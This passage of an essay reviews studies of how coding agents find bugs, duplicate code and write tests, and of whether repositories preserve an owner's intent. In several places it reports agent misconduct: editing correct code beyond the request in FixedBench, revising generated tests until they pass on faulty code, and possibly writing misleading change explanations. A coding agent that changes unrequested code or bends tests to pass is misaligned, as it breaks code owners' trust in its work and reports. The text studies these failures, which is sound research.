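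The list of files is a large hint, since there are usually only one or two and they always contain a bug. Even so, the best of the 17 models, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded on only 20.0% of the 400 tasks in the main comparison. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 18.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 15.8%, and every other model on less than 15%.

On a subset of tasks, Li and colleagues also gave the agents the original bug reports. Success rates rose from 26% to 59% for Opus 4.8 and from 17% to 58% for GLM-5.2. A report can describe both the symptom and the expected behaviour, so it's unclear which one the agents had lacked. Without the reports, they may have overlooked the faulty lines, or read them and thought they were fine.

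Both probably happened. GLM-5.2's success rate fell from 15% to 10% when Li and colleagues added 20 more files to the list, and to 2.5% when the agent had to review every source file. The evidence of intent in the repository had not changed, so the agent must have missed those bugs because it had more files to search. (The percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests that this test used only about 40 tasks.) Opus 4.8 edited only 29% of the places that the original fixes had changed. With so few files to review, it had probably read many of the other faulty lines and seen nothing wrong with them.

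Agents also fixed other things in these files. Li and colleagues asked each agent to write tests for the bugs it thought it had fixed. On 75% of tasks, all of Opus 4.8's tests failed on the old code and passed on the new code, and a judge model agreed that they covered real bugs. But these tests show only that the agent changed the program's behaviour, because the agent itself decided what behaviour was correct and the judge model had no access to the developers.

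Human experts also compared the agents' valid bugs with the recorded ones. The bugs matched 48% of the time for Opus 4.8 but only 10% for GPT-5.5, which reported more than twice as many bugs per task. The 48% figure is hard to reconcile with Opus's 20% success rate, unless the sample was unusually easy or many of Opus's fixes were incomplete. If the figure is accurate, some models are much better than others at picking out the bugs that developers fixed.

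### Results from newer models

Huryn's *Bug Hunt Bench* tests Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, which are newer than any model used in the studies above. The benchmark, last updated in October 2026, contains 105 bugs in two production programs, a code editor extension and an online learning platform. Most of the bugs come from undoing the developers' earlier fixes. The existing tests still pass, and there are no bug reports. A judge model compares each tested model's changes with a hidden list of the bugs and isn't told which model it is grading.

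Sonnet 5.5 at its highest effort setting fixed 57, 54 and 43 bugs in three runs, an average of 49%. Opus 5.5 averaged 40% at its highest setting. Sonnet 5 fixed nine bugs, or 9%, close to the 8% it found in the study by Paina and colleagues, so Sonnet 5.5 would probably do much better on that study's bugs too. Huryn points out that the comparison isn't quite fair to Sonnet 5, because it ran on earlier versions of the agent software and had to compress its working context partway through.

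Sonnet 5.5 also fixed about 26 real bugs per run beyond the planted ones, and the judge recorded no false fixes. Runs took nearly five hours on average and cost about $154 each.

Of the 105 bugs on Huryn's board, 76 have been fixed by at least one of the 43 models. For nearly three quarters of the bugs, the repository therefore contained enough information for some model to recognise and correct the fault without a report. This is strong evidence against the claim that a model can never tell from a repository what needs fixing. This combined count is also a better guide to what can be discovered than any single model's score.

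These results call for caution because the benchmark covers only two programs, and undoing a fix may leave clues in the surrounding code that an ordinary bug would not. All 43 models have missed the other 29 bugs in every run so far. Some of these bugs may depend on undiscoverable facts, or they may just be difficult. Huryn's count of bugs that every model missed has fallen as new models have arrived, so at least some of the bugs that earlier models missed were only difficult.

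### Recognising when nothing needs fixing

An agent that maintains a repository also has to leave correct code alone. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested this with FixedBench, a set of 200 real bug reports from Python projects. The correct fix was already in place as the most recent commit when the agent started, so the agent should have changed nothing except perhaps tests, comments or documentation. The five models tested, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3 Pro, still edited the code in 35–65% of cases.

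The wording of the instructions made a large difference. The table shows how often two of the models correctly left the code alone.

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug first, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug first, and change nothing if it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

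Telling agents to reproduce the bug first did not help by itself. Sonnet 4.6 realised that the bug was gone in about 80% of runs under each of the last two instructions, but it often edited the code anyway unless the instruction said that it could stop. In many of the unwanted edits, then, the agent understood that the code was correct but still acted as though the user wanted a change.

Gloaguen and colleagues count any change to executable code as a failure, and in 87% of Sonnet's failed runs the agent had changed code unrelated to the report. A few of those changes may have fixed real bugs, given how many agents find when they look for them. But a maintainer who forwards an old bug report probably doesn't want unrelated edits.

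Permission to stop also led agents to leave faulty code unchanged more often. For 150 other tasks, Gloaguen and colleagues replaced the correct fix with a failed attempt by a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, so the code still needed work. Given only the bug report, Sonnet 4.6 changed nothing in 71% of these cases. This rose to 81% when the instruction allowed it to stop. For GPT-5.4 mini, the share rose from 77% to 94%.

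With the plain bug report, Sonnet left broken code alone slightly more often than correct code (71% against 65%). The broken cases were harder, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but there is little sign that its decision to edit depended on whether the code was right. It solved 27% of these harder tasks when it started from the original buggy code, but only 9% when the failed fix was already in place. Although the agent always had a written description of the problem, a plausible-looking fix often stopped it from checking the code properly. Current models may be better at this, but Gloaguen and colleagues found that more reasoning effort made almost no difference for GPT-5.4 mini on the correctly fixed code.

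## Why agent-written repositories may hold less evidence of intent

People wrote most of the code in the experiments so far. The snapshots that Paina and colleagues audited date from January 2025, when coding agents had barely begun contributing to open-source projects. Intent may be harder to recover from a repository that agents wrote, because more of its code may be there for no particular reason. There is good evidence that agents duplicate code more than people do, and that their programs get more convoluted as the agents extend them. There is much less evidence on whether this makes the owner's intent harder to recover, since most studies measure how tidy the code is.

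### Signal and noise in a repository

A feature of the code, such as a number, a check or a separate function, is a signal of intent if it would probably have been different had the owner wanted something else, and noise if it would have been there anyway. We can measure this with the ratio of the feature's probability under one intent to its probability under another. A ratio far from one should change a reader's estimate of what the owner wanted, while a ratio of one should leave it unchanged, as with the line whose author was as likely to make a mistake as not.

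A repository has a low signal-to-noise ratio when few of its features reflect a deliberate choice and many are defaults, copies or leftovers. Noise can still be correct. An agent may put in a 30-day limit because many shops have one, and the owner may be happy with it, but a reader can't infer that from the number alone.

Code that an agent adds without a specific reason can also make the existing evidence of intent less useful. Suppose people wrote the shop's program, which checks in 100 places whether an order has a delivery address. In 80 of those places the author had a reason, such as knowing that orders for gift vouchers have no address. An agent then extends the program and adds 700 more checks without any such reason. The 80 meaningful checks are still there, but a check picked at random now has a 10% chance of having a reason behind it, down from 80%. Unless maintainers can tell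 the two kinds apart, they have to treat all 800 as probably pointless or all 800 as possibly important.

### How copying hides an exception

Engler and colleagues found bugs in Linux by treating rare exceptions to common patterns as probable mistakes. Noise can make this method fail, since some patterns are coincidences, as when a program happens to call one function after another.

To separate rules from coincidences, Engler and colleagues counted how often the code followed each possible rule and calculated

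z = (e/n − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here *n* is the number of places where the rule could apply, *e* is the number that follow it, and *p₀* is the share they expected to follow it, usually 0.9. *z* is the number of standard errors by which the observed share exceeds the expected share. They ranked the exceptions by *z* and inspected them from the top down until too many were false alarms.

Suppose the shop's program displays an order in 100 places, and 99 of them first check that the order belongs to the logged-in customer. The observed share is 0.99 and the standard error is 0.03, so *z* is 3.0. The one place without the check ranks near the top of the list and is probably a security hole.

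Now suppose an agent adds 40 pages to the site by copying the faulty page. Only 99 of 140 places now follow the rule, about 71%, and *z* falls to about −7.6. The exceptions drop to the bottom of the list, although the owner's wishes haven't changed and the program has 41 holes instead of one. Ten copies would be enough to bring *z* to zero. Engler and colleagues also tested the opposite of each rule. After 2,000 copies, the opposite rule would score about 8.1, and the 99 correct pages would look like the mistakes.

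The formula gives the wrong result here because it counts the 41 faulty pages separately, although they all come from a single mistake. A reader who knew this could count them as one and get back to a *z* of 3.0.

Knowing which parts of a repository an agent wrote would help, but the repository may not record this. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, studied 7.8 million commits from 1,226 established open-source repositories. They removed the signatures that agents leave and trained detectors to tell agents' commits from people's. Agents had made about 6% of the commits. When the best detector on the full test set flagged a commit as an agent's, it was right only a third of the time.

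The example of 40 copies is invented, but Lopopolo reports that OpenAI's agent Codex does copy patterns it finds in the repository, including poor ones, and that over time this "inevitably leads to drift". A current agent would probably notice the shop's security holes, because the rule that customers shouldn't see each other's orders is common in other software. Copying is more harmful when a rule is specific to one project. If the shop's accountant needs a record of every price change, and the agent copies a page that doesn't keep one, the agent can't detect the mistake from general knowledge of software.

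### Duplicates, leftovers and unexplained checks

In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents rewrite code that already exists. They built 75 chains of five tasks each in mature Python libraries. Each task started a fresh session, but the agent's earlier code stayed in the repository. The instructions listed the functions the agent had already written and encouraged it to use them. A reference solution showed which existing functions would be useful.

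The agents read almost all of their own relevant functions on every task, but the share they called fell from 83.9% to 69.1% over the course of the chains. Showing them the full source of their earlier functions barely helped, so they weren't simply failing to find the code. Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem, because the agents' pass rates hardly changed.

Ma and colleagues also counted an existing function as duplicated if new code called at least 80% of the same functions without calling the function itself. Such duplicates appeared in 13.8% of the chains after one task and 50.8% after five. The count is cumulative, and if each task had the same independent 13.8% chance of adding a duplicate, about 52% of chains would have one after five tasks. The figures therefore show duplicates building up at a steady rate. The fall in reuse is better evidence that the agents got worse.

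Duplicate functions make intent harder to infer once they begin to differ. Suppose the shop's program has five functions that calculate the return deadline, and one allows 14 days instead of 30. The owner may want a shorter limit for some goods, or someone may have changed the limit and missed four copies. If a program had only one deadline function, adding a second would suggest that somebody had a reason to write it, but another function suggests very little when the program is full of duplicates. Still, the difference gives a reader something to ask about, which five identical mistakes would not.

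Reviewers don't seem to filter out duplicate code. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that, compared with people, agents write more code that repeats existing functions in different words, but that reviewers responded less negatively to agents' pull requests than to people's.

The largest body of data on duplication comes from GitClear and GitKraken, two companies that sell tools to software teams. They analysed 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. According to LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026), they found that duplication (runs of at least five repeated lines) rose by 81%. Moved code, which they treat as a sign of reuse, fell by 70%, and changes to code that nobody had touched for a year fell by 74%.

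These figures compare periods, so they can't show how much of the change AI caused. Only about a quarter of the commits were AI-assisted. If duplication in the rest had stayed the same and all commits were of similar size, the AI-assisted ones would have needed more than four times the old level of duplication to produce an 81% rise. This is possible, but undeclared AI use or other changes in how people work may also have contributed.

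In *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers*, GitClear's chief executive, Harding (2026), asks whether the tools make developers productive or productive developers adopt the tools. GitClear's *Atlas of Developer Analytics* reports that heavy AI users wrote 4–10 times as much lasting code as non-users, but also had nine times as much churn (code soon rewritten or deleted).

Agents also leave unused code behind. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, compared functions and classes that agents and people had added to open-source projects. Developers later removed 7.3% of the agents' additions and 4.1% of the people's. The median time to removal was three days for the agents' additions and 34 days for the people's, so the agents may have meant many of the removed additions to be provisional. Removed code can't mislead anyone, but some unused code stays.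 If the shop's program contains a function that extends the return period at Christmas and nothing calls it, the owner may be waiting for December or may have dropped the idea a year ago.

Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) report a more extreme case in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*. A designer had used AI to build an app, and the freelancer hired to tidy it up deleted more than 90 of its 100 files. They analysed 1,154 Reddit and Hacker News posts and did not interview anyone. Because they searched for the exact phrase "ai slop" in September 2025, their sample over-represents people who were already annoyed, and they don't claim to know how common any complaint is.

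Unexplained error handling may do the most harm to evidence of intent. GitClear found that code caught an error and carried on without dealing with the cause 47% more often in 2026 than in the base year. Harding told LeadDev that maintainers eventually have to work out which error handling somebody added for a reason and which an AI added for convenience. If the shop's program silently skips orders without an address, the owner may have wanted that for gift vouchers, or an agent may have done it to suppress a crash, in which case some customers' parcels are never sent.

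Such code also breaks an assumption that bug-finding tools rely on. Engler and colleagues assumed that programmers don't write pointless checks, so a check for a null pointer showed that the programmer thought the pointer could be null. If an agent adds checks out of habit, they aren't evidence of such a belief, and a tool that looks for contradictions will report many that don't matter.

Agents may also weaken the evidence that names provide. In *What is the quality of software that AI writes?*, a developer who worked with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 complains of unexplained constants and hard-to-decipher function names. When the developer objected, the agent admitted that the code was "naming implementation mechanics instead of stating intent". This is one person's experience, and they also found that GPT-5.6 could produce a good design for a hard problem when told to look carefully.

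### Change descriptions that repeat the code

Developers can record the reason for a change in the commit message or pull request description. In July 2026 the software engineer Kenton Varda banned AI-written change descriptions from his team, including those in issues and tickets. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, he called them "worse than useless" for review because they listed details he could easily see in the code and left out the broader explanation he needed to understand it.

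A commit message that anyone could write from the changed lines adds nothing for a reader who has those lines. *Lore* (2026), a proposal for recording decisions in commit messages, similarly calls agents' messages in general a lossy summary of the change. In the repositories that Horikawa and colleagues studied, the typical Claude Code message had 73 words and the typical human one had 10, but a message's length does not show whether it adds information.

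Several studies have found that agents describe changes well, but their measures often favor descriptions that repeat what the code shows. Pham and Ghaleb had a model write a message from the changed lines alone, then measured how similar the real message was to it. Agents' messages scored 0.72 and people's 0.68. A high score means the message is accurate, but also that a reader could have predicted it from the code. A message such as "the supplier stops taking stock back after 45 days" would probably score badly, although it is what a maintainer would want to know. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found that agents' descriptions matched their code slightly better than people's did, but the same objection applies.

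Pham and Ghaleb's other results partly fit Varda's complaint. The broader explanation belongs in the pull request description, and agents' descriptions matched the commit messages slightly less well than people's did (0.86 against 0.88). These scores again measure similarity.

The best evidence against Varda's view comes from *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), which directly examined whether commit messages gave reasons. Of 2,823 messages in agents' security-related pull requests, 70.4% stated both what had changed and why. But reasons are easy to give for security fixes, since almost everyone wants to keep attackers out. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found that most agents wrote fewer good messages for new features and bug fixes than for documentation, tests and performance work. A reader most needs to know what the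 owner asked for when the code adds a new feature.

A message can also give the wrong reason for a change. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) warns that agents could produce misleading explanations at scale, because they write descriptions without human oversight. If an agent guesses the owner's reason and saves the guess in the history, the guess looks like strong evidence. But the agent also has the user's request when it writes the message. It could easily copy the request into the message, which would give later readers more evidence of intent than most people's messages do.

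### What happens as agents extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents build programs from scratch and then extend them several times. It has 36 problems with 196 stages in total. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text, and later stages add other programming languages, searches by code structure and automatic fixes. At each stage the agent receives the new requirements and its own earlier code, but not the earlier conversation or the tests.

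Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decline, verbosity and erosion. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other lines or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion measures how concentrated the program's complexity is in a few tangled functions. To calculate it, they multiplied each function's cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through it) by the square root of its length, then found the share of the total that came from functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10.

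Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The increase in verbosity came almost entirely from duplication, which grew by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns hardly changed. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 replaced a standard tool for reading command-line options with its own code, which handled each of seven options in two nearly identical branches. The program's main function grew from 38 lines to 240.

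Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 Python repositories. Erosion had risen over time in 53% of them, so people's code declines too. The repositories scored much better on average than the agents' programs, but the size of the difference depended heavily on the agents' instructions, as the table shows.

| | Verbosity | Erosion | Stages passing every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human repositories | 19% | 34% | – |
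| All agents, plain instructions | 44% | 68% | – |
| GPT-5.5, plain instructions | 32% | 49% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5, told to avoid wasteful code | 21% | 21% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.4, plain instructions | 33% | 51% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.4, told to avoid wasteful code | 24% | 28% | 9.2% |

When given a list of bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5 produced code that was about as concise as the human repositories and less eroded. This suggests that much of the mess in agents' code comes from default habits that an instruction can change. However, GPT-5.5 passed every test on fewer stages when given the list. In most cases the code still got worse over the stages, and only GPT-5.4's code was better at the last stage than at the first.

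Orlanski and colleagues also report that verbosity grew about seven times as fast per step in agents' code as in people's. This comparison is less useful because each agent step was a whole new feature, while each human step was the gap between two randomly chosen commits. The human repositories were also mostly established projects, whereas the agents' programs were new.

### Agents that clean up

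Lopopolo writes that the team behind the million-line OpenAI repository at first spent every Friday, a fifth of its working week, cleaning up what it called "AI slop", and still couldn't keep pace with the agents. The team then wrote its preferences into the repository as rules for agents, such as using shared helper functions instead of writing their own, and checking data where it enters the program instead of guessing its structure. Background agents regularly look for violations and open small pull requests to fix them, most of which a person can review in under a minute.

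These rules reduce the noise. Shared helpers mean fewer duplicates, and if checks belong only where data enters, a check anywhere else probably has a reason. Written rules also make the statistics unnecessary. If the shop's repository states that every order page must check who is logged in, an agent can find all 41 faulty pages, and could do so no matter how many were faulty. But the agent then gets the intent from the written rule and no longer has to infer it from the code.

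Making code uniform can also remove evidence of intent. Suppose the shop does want a 14-day limit for electronics, but nobody wrote that down. A cleanup agent that finds two nearly identical deadline functions may merge them and apply 30 days to everything. The result is easier to maintain, but the only trace of the owner's decision is gone from the current code. Lopopolo doesn't report any such case, and says the team doesn't yet know how well a fully agent-written system stays coherent over years.

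Human-written repositories also hold limited evidence of intent. Before language models were common, the median commit message in Horikawa and colleagues' data had seven words, which leaves little room for reasons. They also found that agents' code looks fairly similar to people's. Given one commit by an agent and one by a person, a detector that saw only the changed lines rated the agent's as more likely to be agent-written 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Message length and the size of the change were much better clues to whether an agent wrote a commit.

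Agents' changes don't seem to fail more often than human ones, at least in projects that people supervise. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers undid Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human commits. Both studies looked at open-source projects, and Horikawa and colleagues included only projects that began before April 2020. Agents in these projects work among code that people wrote and still maintain, so the results may not carry over to an unsupervised codebase.

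### Poor maintainability and lost intent

Most of these studies measure what Storey calls technical debt, not intent debt. A 240-line function with a comment explaining each branch is unpleasant to change, but a reader can still tell what the owner wanted. Duplication, complexity, churn and reverted commits show how hard code is to maintain. They are evidence of lost intent only if arguments like the ones above hold.

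Baltes and colleagues quote a post by someone who reviews agent-written code and says it lacks signs of intent. The reviewer could find places in coworkers' bad code "where they encoded their deep understanding", but wrote that "with AI slop there is nothing". This is a single comment from a discussion of slop, and a reviewer who expects to find nothing may not look very hard.

Measures of tidiness may not even predict how well an agent works with the code. Across the runs in *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.02) between a program's erosion and its pass rate at the next stage. Erosion was weakly correlated with the cost of the next stage (0.17), and the number of lines predicted that cost much better (0.50). A tangled program seems to cost somewhat more to extend, but these results give little reason to think that the tangle itself hides what the program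 should do.

A direct test would give a person and an agent the same requirements, then ask new readers to recover those requirements from each program. None of these studies did that. *SlopCodeBench* comes closest, because at each stage the agent has to work out from its own code which earlier behaviour it must preserve. GPT-5.5 passed all the new tests on 28.1% of stages, but passed both the new tests and those from earlier stages on only 14.8%. Nearly half of the programs that passed the new tests therefore failed an older one. Some of those failures began at earlier stages, since the agent never saw the tests and an early mistake can persist. Only a test that passed at one stage and failed at the next would show that the agent had broken behaviour it should have been able to identify from its own code.

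## Tests and existing behaviour as substitutes for stated intent

A test pairs an input with the output its author expected, so it can record intent. But when a model writes tests after reading the code, it often takes the expected outputs from the code, faults included. Such tests can't show whether the program's original behaviour was right, but they can still reveal when a later change alters it, which is most of what a team needs to translate a program into another language.

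### The oracle problem

A tool can easily generate thousands of test inputs and measure which lines of code they run. Judging whether the program's outputs are correct is harder, because somebody has to know what the program should have done, which software testers call the oracle problem.

Older test generators work without stated intent by assuming that the current program is correct. EvoSuite and Randoop, for example, run the program and record what it does as the expected result (Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni, 2025, *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*). These regression tests can catch accidental changes later, but they can't find faults in the version they were generated from.

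A language model could do better, because it can use names, comments and patterns learned from similar programs. Bodicoat and colleagues tested this on 36 real bugs in Java projects by taking tests that developers had written to expose the bugs, removing the expected results, and having two older models fill them in. Given the whole faulty class, the models wrote a check that failed on the faulty code and passed on the corrected code about 54% of the time, so they don't always copy what the code does.

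However, the developers' tests revealed much of what the code was meant to do. One test covered code that was supposed to make an independent copy of an object, which a comment described as a "deep copy". The test changed the original after copying it, so a reader could guess that the copy should have stayed the same. The models also didn't have to find an input that triggered the bug.

### How a test locks in a fault

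Suppose the shop's owner wants to accept returns on day 30, but an agent has written this function:

```python
def can_return(days_since_purchase):
    return days_since_purchase < 30
```

Another agent is asked to add tests. It reads the function and writes:

```python
def test_return_window():
    assert can_return(29) == True
    assert can_return(30) == False
```

Both checks pass. The test runs every line of the function and covers the boundary between accepting and refusing, so a reviewer has no reason to look more closely.

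Months later a customer complains, and the owner asks for a fix. An agent changes `<` to `<=`, and the second check fails. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) calls this a fault-enforcing test, one that passes on the faulty code and fails once somebody corrects it. The agent must decide whether the fix or the test is wrong. Here the owner's request shows that the test is wrong, but an agent that audits the repository without such a request will see what looks like a deliberate decision to refuse returns on day 30.

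An agent could be badly misled if it treats a test as independent evidence of intent when the test's author copied the expected result from the code. In the earlier calculation with a 5% slip rate, the code alone left an 11% chance that the line was wrong. A second, independent statement from an equally careful author would lower that chance to 0.6%, but a copied result adds no information about the owner's wishes, so the chance should stay at 11%.

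### Faults injected into real pull requests

Charoosaei and colleagues measured how often a model writes such tests. They took 145 merged pull requests from three large Python libraries, SciPy (scientific computing), pandas (data analysis) and Qiskit (quantum computing). They then made small changes to the functions involved, such as replacing a comparison or a constant, to produce 60,780 altered versions.

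The experiment included only changes that the project's own tests missed but that a model could catch when it saw the correct and faulty functions side by side. This left 16,416 faults for which the experiment also produced a regression test. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote these tests from the code before the pull request, the faulty code after it and the diff between them, without seeing the correct version. If a test failed on the faulty code, the model revised the test, for up to six turns in total.

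| Result of the generated test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforces the fault (passes on faulty code, fails on correct code) | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Reveals the fault (fails on faulty code, passes on correct code) | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

The tests enforced the fault 3.5–6.5 times as often as they revealed it. In 92 of the 145 pull requests, at least one injected fault led to a test that enforced it. For instance, one fault in SciPy inverted a check for a missing optimizer, so calling the function with its default settings raised an error, and the model wrote a test that required that error.

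The revision step explains part of this gap. If the model first wrote a correct expectation, its test failed on the faulty code, and the model had to keep revising the test until it passed or the turns ran out. The fault-revealing tests in the table are those still failing at the end, which ordinary test generators would have discarded. We therefore can't tell from the table how often the model's first expectation was correct. Among the tests an ordinary generator would have kept, 11% to 29% enforced the fault, depending on the project.

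Charoosaei and colleagues suggest that tools should report a failing test as a possible fault in the code instead of repairing or discarding the test. This seems sensible, because agents in the FixedBench experiment left correct code alone more often when the instructions allowed them to.

The faults were also artificial. A changed constant may be easier to spot than a real misunderstanding of what the owner wanted, and many of the faults that the tests revealed were obvious. The researchers used Haiku 4.5, a small model, and did not test any stronger ones. They think stronger models might do worse because those models are better at following an instruction to make a test pass.

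They also followed 2,480 pairs of faults and fault-enforcing tests through later pull requests, reinserting the same fault into each new version of the project. By the end, 83–91% of the tests still passed only on the faulty code. In nearly all the other cases, developers had rewritten the faulty lines. The generated tests eventually caught the fault in only seven pairs, all in pandas.

This persistence mainly reflects how rarely the projects rewrote the code in question, since nobody in the simulation tried to fix the fault or edit the test. The typical pair was followed for only four to nine months. Still, the result shows that ordinary work elsewhere in a project can't be relied on to expose these tests as wrong soon.

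In a final simulation, Charoosaei and colleagues let faults pile up in one codebase, each with a fault-enforcing test, until some versions contained more than 20. At the end, 83–92% of the faults still had a test enforcing them. The developers' own tests caught 14–30% of the faults. This is a lower bound, because other tests failed only when all of the faults were present, and the researchers couldn't trace those failures to a single fault. Counting those failures would raise the share to at most 34–57%.

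These detection rates are low partly because the researchers chose only faults that the developers' tests had initially missed. The researchers call the simulation a deliberately adverse stress test, and it doesn't estimate how many such faults a real project contains.

### Writing tests from a description

A model that has a description of the task can take the expected results for its tests from that description. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, tested whether models do this. They had five models write solutions to short programming tasks, kept wrong solutions whose faults were fairly hard to catch, and then asked the same models to write tests.

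Tests that a model wrote after the faulty code, in the same conversation, caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests it wrote in a new conversation from the task description alone. Models that saw both the description and the code caught only about two percentage points more faults than models that saw the code alone, so they seem to have relied mostly on the code.

Asking the models to summarise the code first, reason step by step or check their own tests didn't close the gap. The number of tests and the share of lines they ran don't explain it. In many cases, tests written from the description alone triggered the faults less often than the other tests did, but they still caught more, which suggests that their expected results were more often correct.

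In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) found an even larger gap between triggering a fault and catching it. They collected 6,066 hard-to-find faults in model-written code and had models write the tests as well. Sets of tests chosen for high coverage triggered roughly a third of the faults, meaning they ran the program on an input where it went wrong, but caught only 1–2%. Hiding the code and having the model write the expected results from the task description raised detection by about 6.6 percentage points on average.

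Even tests written from only a description missed three quarters of the faults in the study by Konstantinou and colleagues, possibly because a model misreads the same description in the same way twice. If the shop's owner asks for returns "within 30 days", a model might write code that refuses returns on day 30 and then, without looking at the code, write a test that expects that refusal. A different model or a person might read the phrase differently, and the disagreement would at least show that somebody needs to ask the owner.

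The descriptions didn't have to be very good to be useful. When Konstantinou and colleagues used deliberately vague or incomplete versions on one set of tasks, tests based on them still caught 11–14 percentage points more faults than tests based on both the original description and the code.

In a small pilot study, *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eisty (2026) wrote a plain-language requirement for each of ten real bugs from a Java library. Without seeing the library's code, five models then turned the requirements into small programs meant to calculate the correct result for any input. Programs from the best model, DeepSeek-V3, matched the researchers' reference program on an average of 89% of test cases, and those from the weakest, Mistral 7B, on 66%. Every model got a rule about time zones completely right, but none did well on a rule for choosing a number's type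 from its digit count.

Four of the five models agreed with the requirement more often than with the library's actual behaviour, usually by two or three percentage points. But Ma and Eisty worked out each requirement from the fix the developers had already made. The study therefore shows that models can often turn a written statement of intent into a usable oracle, but not that anyone would have written the relevant statement before the bug appeared. In the shop, "returns are accepted up to and including the thirtieth day" makes the correct test easy to write, but an owner who has never thought about day 30 may just write "30 days".

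### When the old program is the oracle

For some jobs, copying what the code does is the right approach. When a team moves a program to another language or reconstructs missing source code, the new version should usually behave like the old one. An agent can then check the new version against the old one without knowing why the old one behaves as it does.

Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes a very large example. Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript, and it consisted mostly of 535,496 lines in the programming language Zig. Sumner wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. Up to 64 Claude agents at a time did the translation in 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000. (Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner.)

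The main check was Bun's existing test suite. The tests are written in TypeScript and don't depend on the language Bun is built in, so the same tests worked on both versions. Willison called this a crucial enabling factor. On Linux, the suite made almost 1.4 million checks. The Rust version passed the whole suite on all six platforms before Sumner merged it, and nobody had skipped or deleted tests to make it pass. Reviewer agents also compared the translated files with the originals, and Sumner read much of the code side by side.

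Even so, the new version had 19 known regressions, all of which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, the old version ignored a stray final byte in certain text, while the Rust version crashed. The team restored the old behaviour without having to work out whether ignoring the byte had been a good idea.

The agents also copied at least one old mistake into the Rust translation, an off-by-one error in the code that stores file names. A million checks had not exposed the error in either version. It was discovered because the port had also lowered a limit by accident, and large projects started to reach the faulty line.

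Reconstructing a video game allows an even stricter check. *Snowboard Kids 2 is 100% Decompiled* (Lewis) describes a project to recover source code for a 1999 Nintendo 64 game. The original programmers wrote the game in C, but players received only the machine code. In a "matching" decompilation, people and agents write new C code until the compiler turns it into exactly the same instructions, in the same order and using the same registers (the processor's small storage slots).

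After almost two years, every function in the game has C code that passes this check. Lewis credits a community of volunteers first, but says coding agents greatly sped up the work. AI has since made such projects much easier, and *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, October 2026) reported that one community was closing for that reason.

A match is better evidence than any set of tests, because identical instructions do the same thing on every input, including untested ones. But a reader learns little from it about what the code is for. Lewis writes that "a 100% match doesn't mean the source is perfectly understood", and many functions still have machine-generated names. *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude* (Willison, 2025) quotes a post in which Lewis says a good match should also look like something a programmer of the period would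 have written, which can't be checked by comparing instructions.

### Why a faithful copy doesn't show which behaviour is wrong

A port is correct if the new program gives the same output as the old one on every input. A perfect port therefore keeps every bug in the old program, and comparing the two programs' outputs reveals no problems.

Comparing a translated program's behaviour with the original's can reveal every difference between them, but not which version is right. Suppose an agent translates the shop's program into Rust. If the new version refuses returns on day 30, as the original does, it passes. If the new version accepts them because the agent correctly guessed that the owner wants to, the comparison reports an error, just as it would if the agent had accidentally made the program accept returns on day 300.

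This also happened in the Bun port, where one test gave Bun a settings file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expected it to report an error. The Rust version used less memory for each level, so it read the file and failed the test. According to its name, the test checked that Bun reported an error "instead of crashing". Reading the file avoids a crash at least as well as reporting an error does, but it isn't what the old program did. An agent that only tried to match the old results would have had to make Bun worse by rejecting a file it could read.

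The new version of Bun also fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig version, including memory leaks, crashes and help text in the wrong colours. Sumner didn't need the old program as a test oracle for these bugs, and it would have been a wrong one because it contained them. The team could recognise faults such as memory leaks without a statement of intent, but recognising a wrong return period requires one.

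The quality of the tests also matters. Bun's suite developed alongside a tool with millions of downloads, whose users report bugs. In an unsupervised codebase, an agent may have generated most of the tests from the code. Those tests could still support a port, since they record what the program does. But if the agent then treats them as evidence of what the owner wanted, it may reject fixes to the program's faults.

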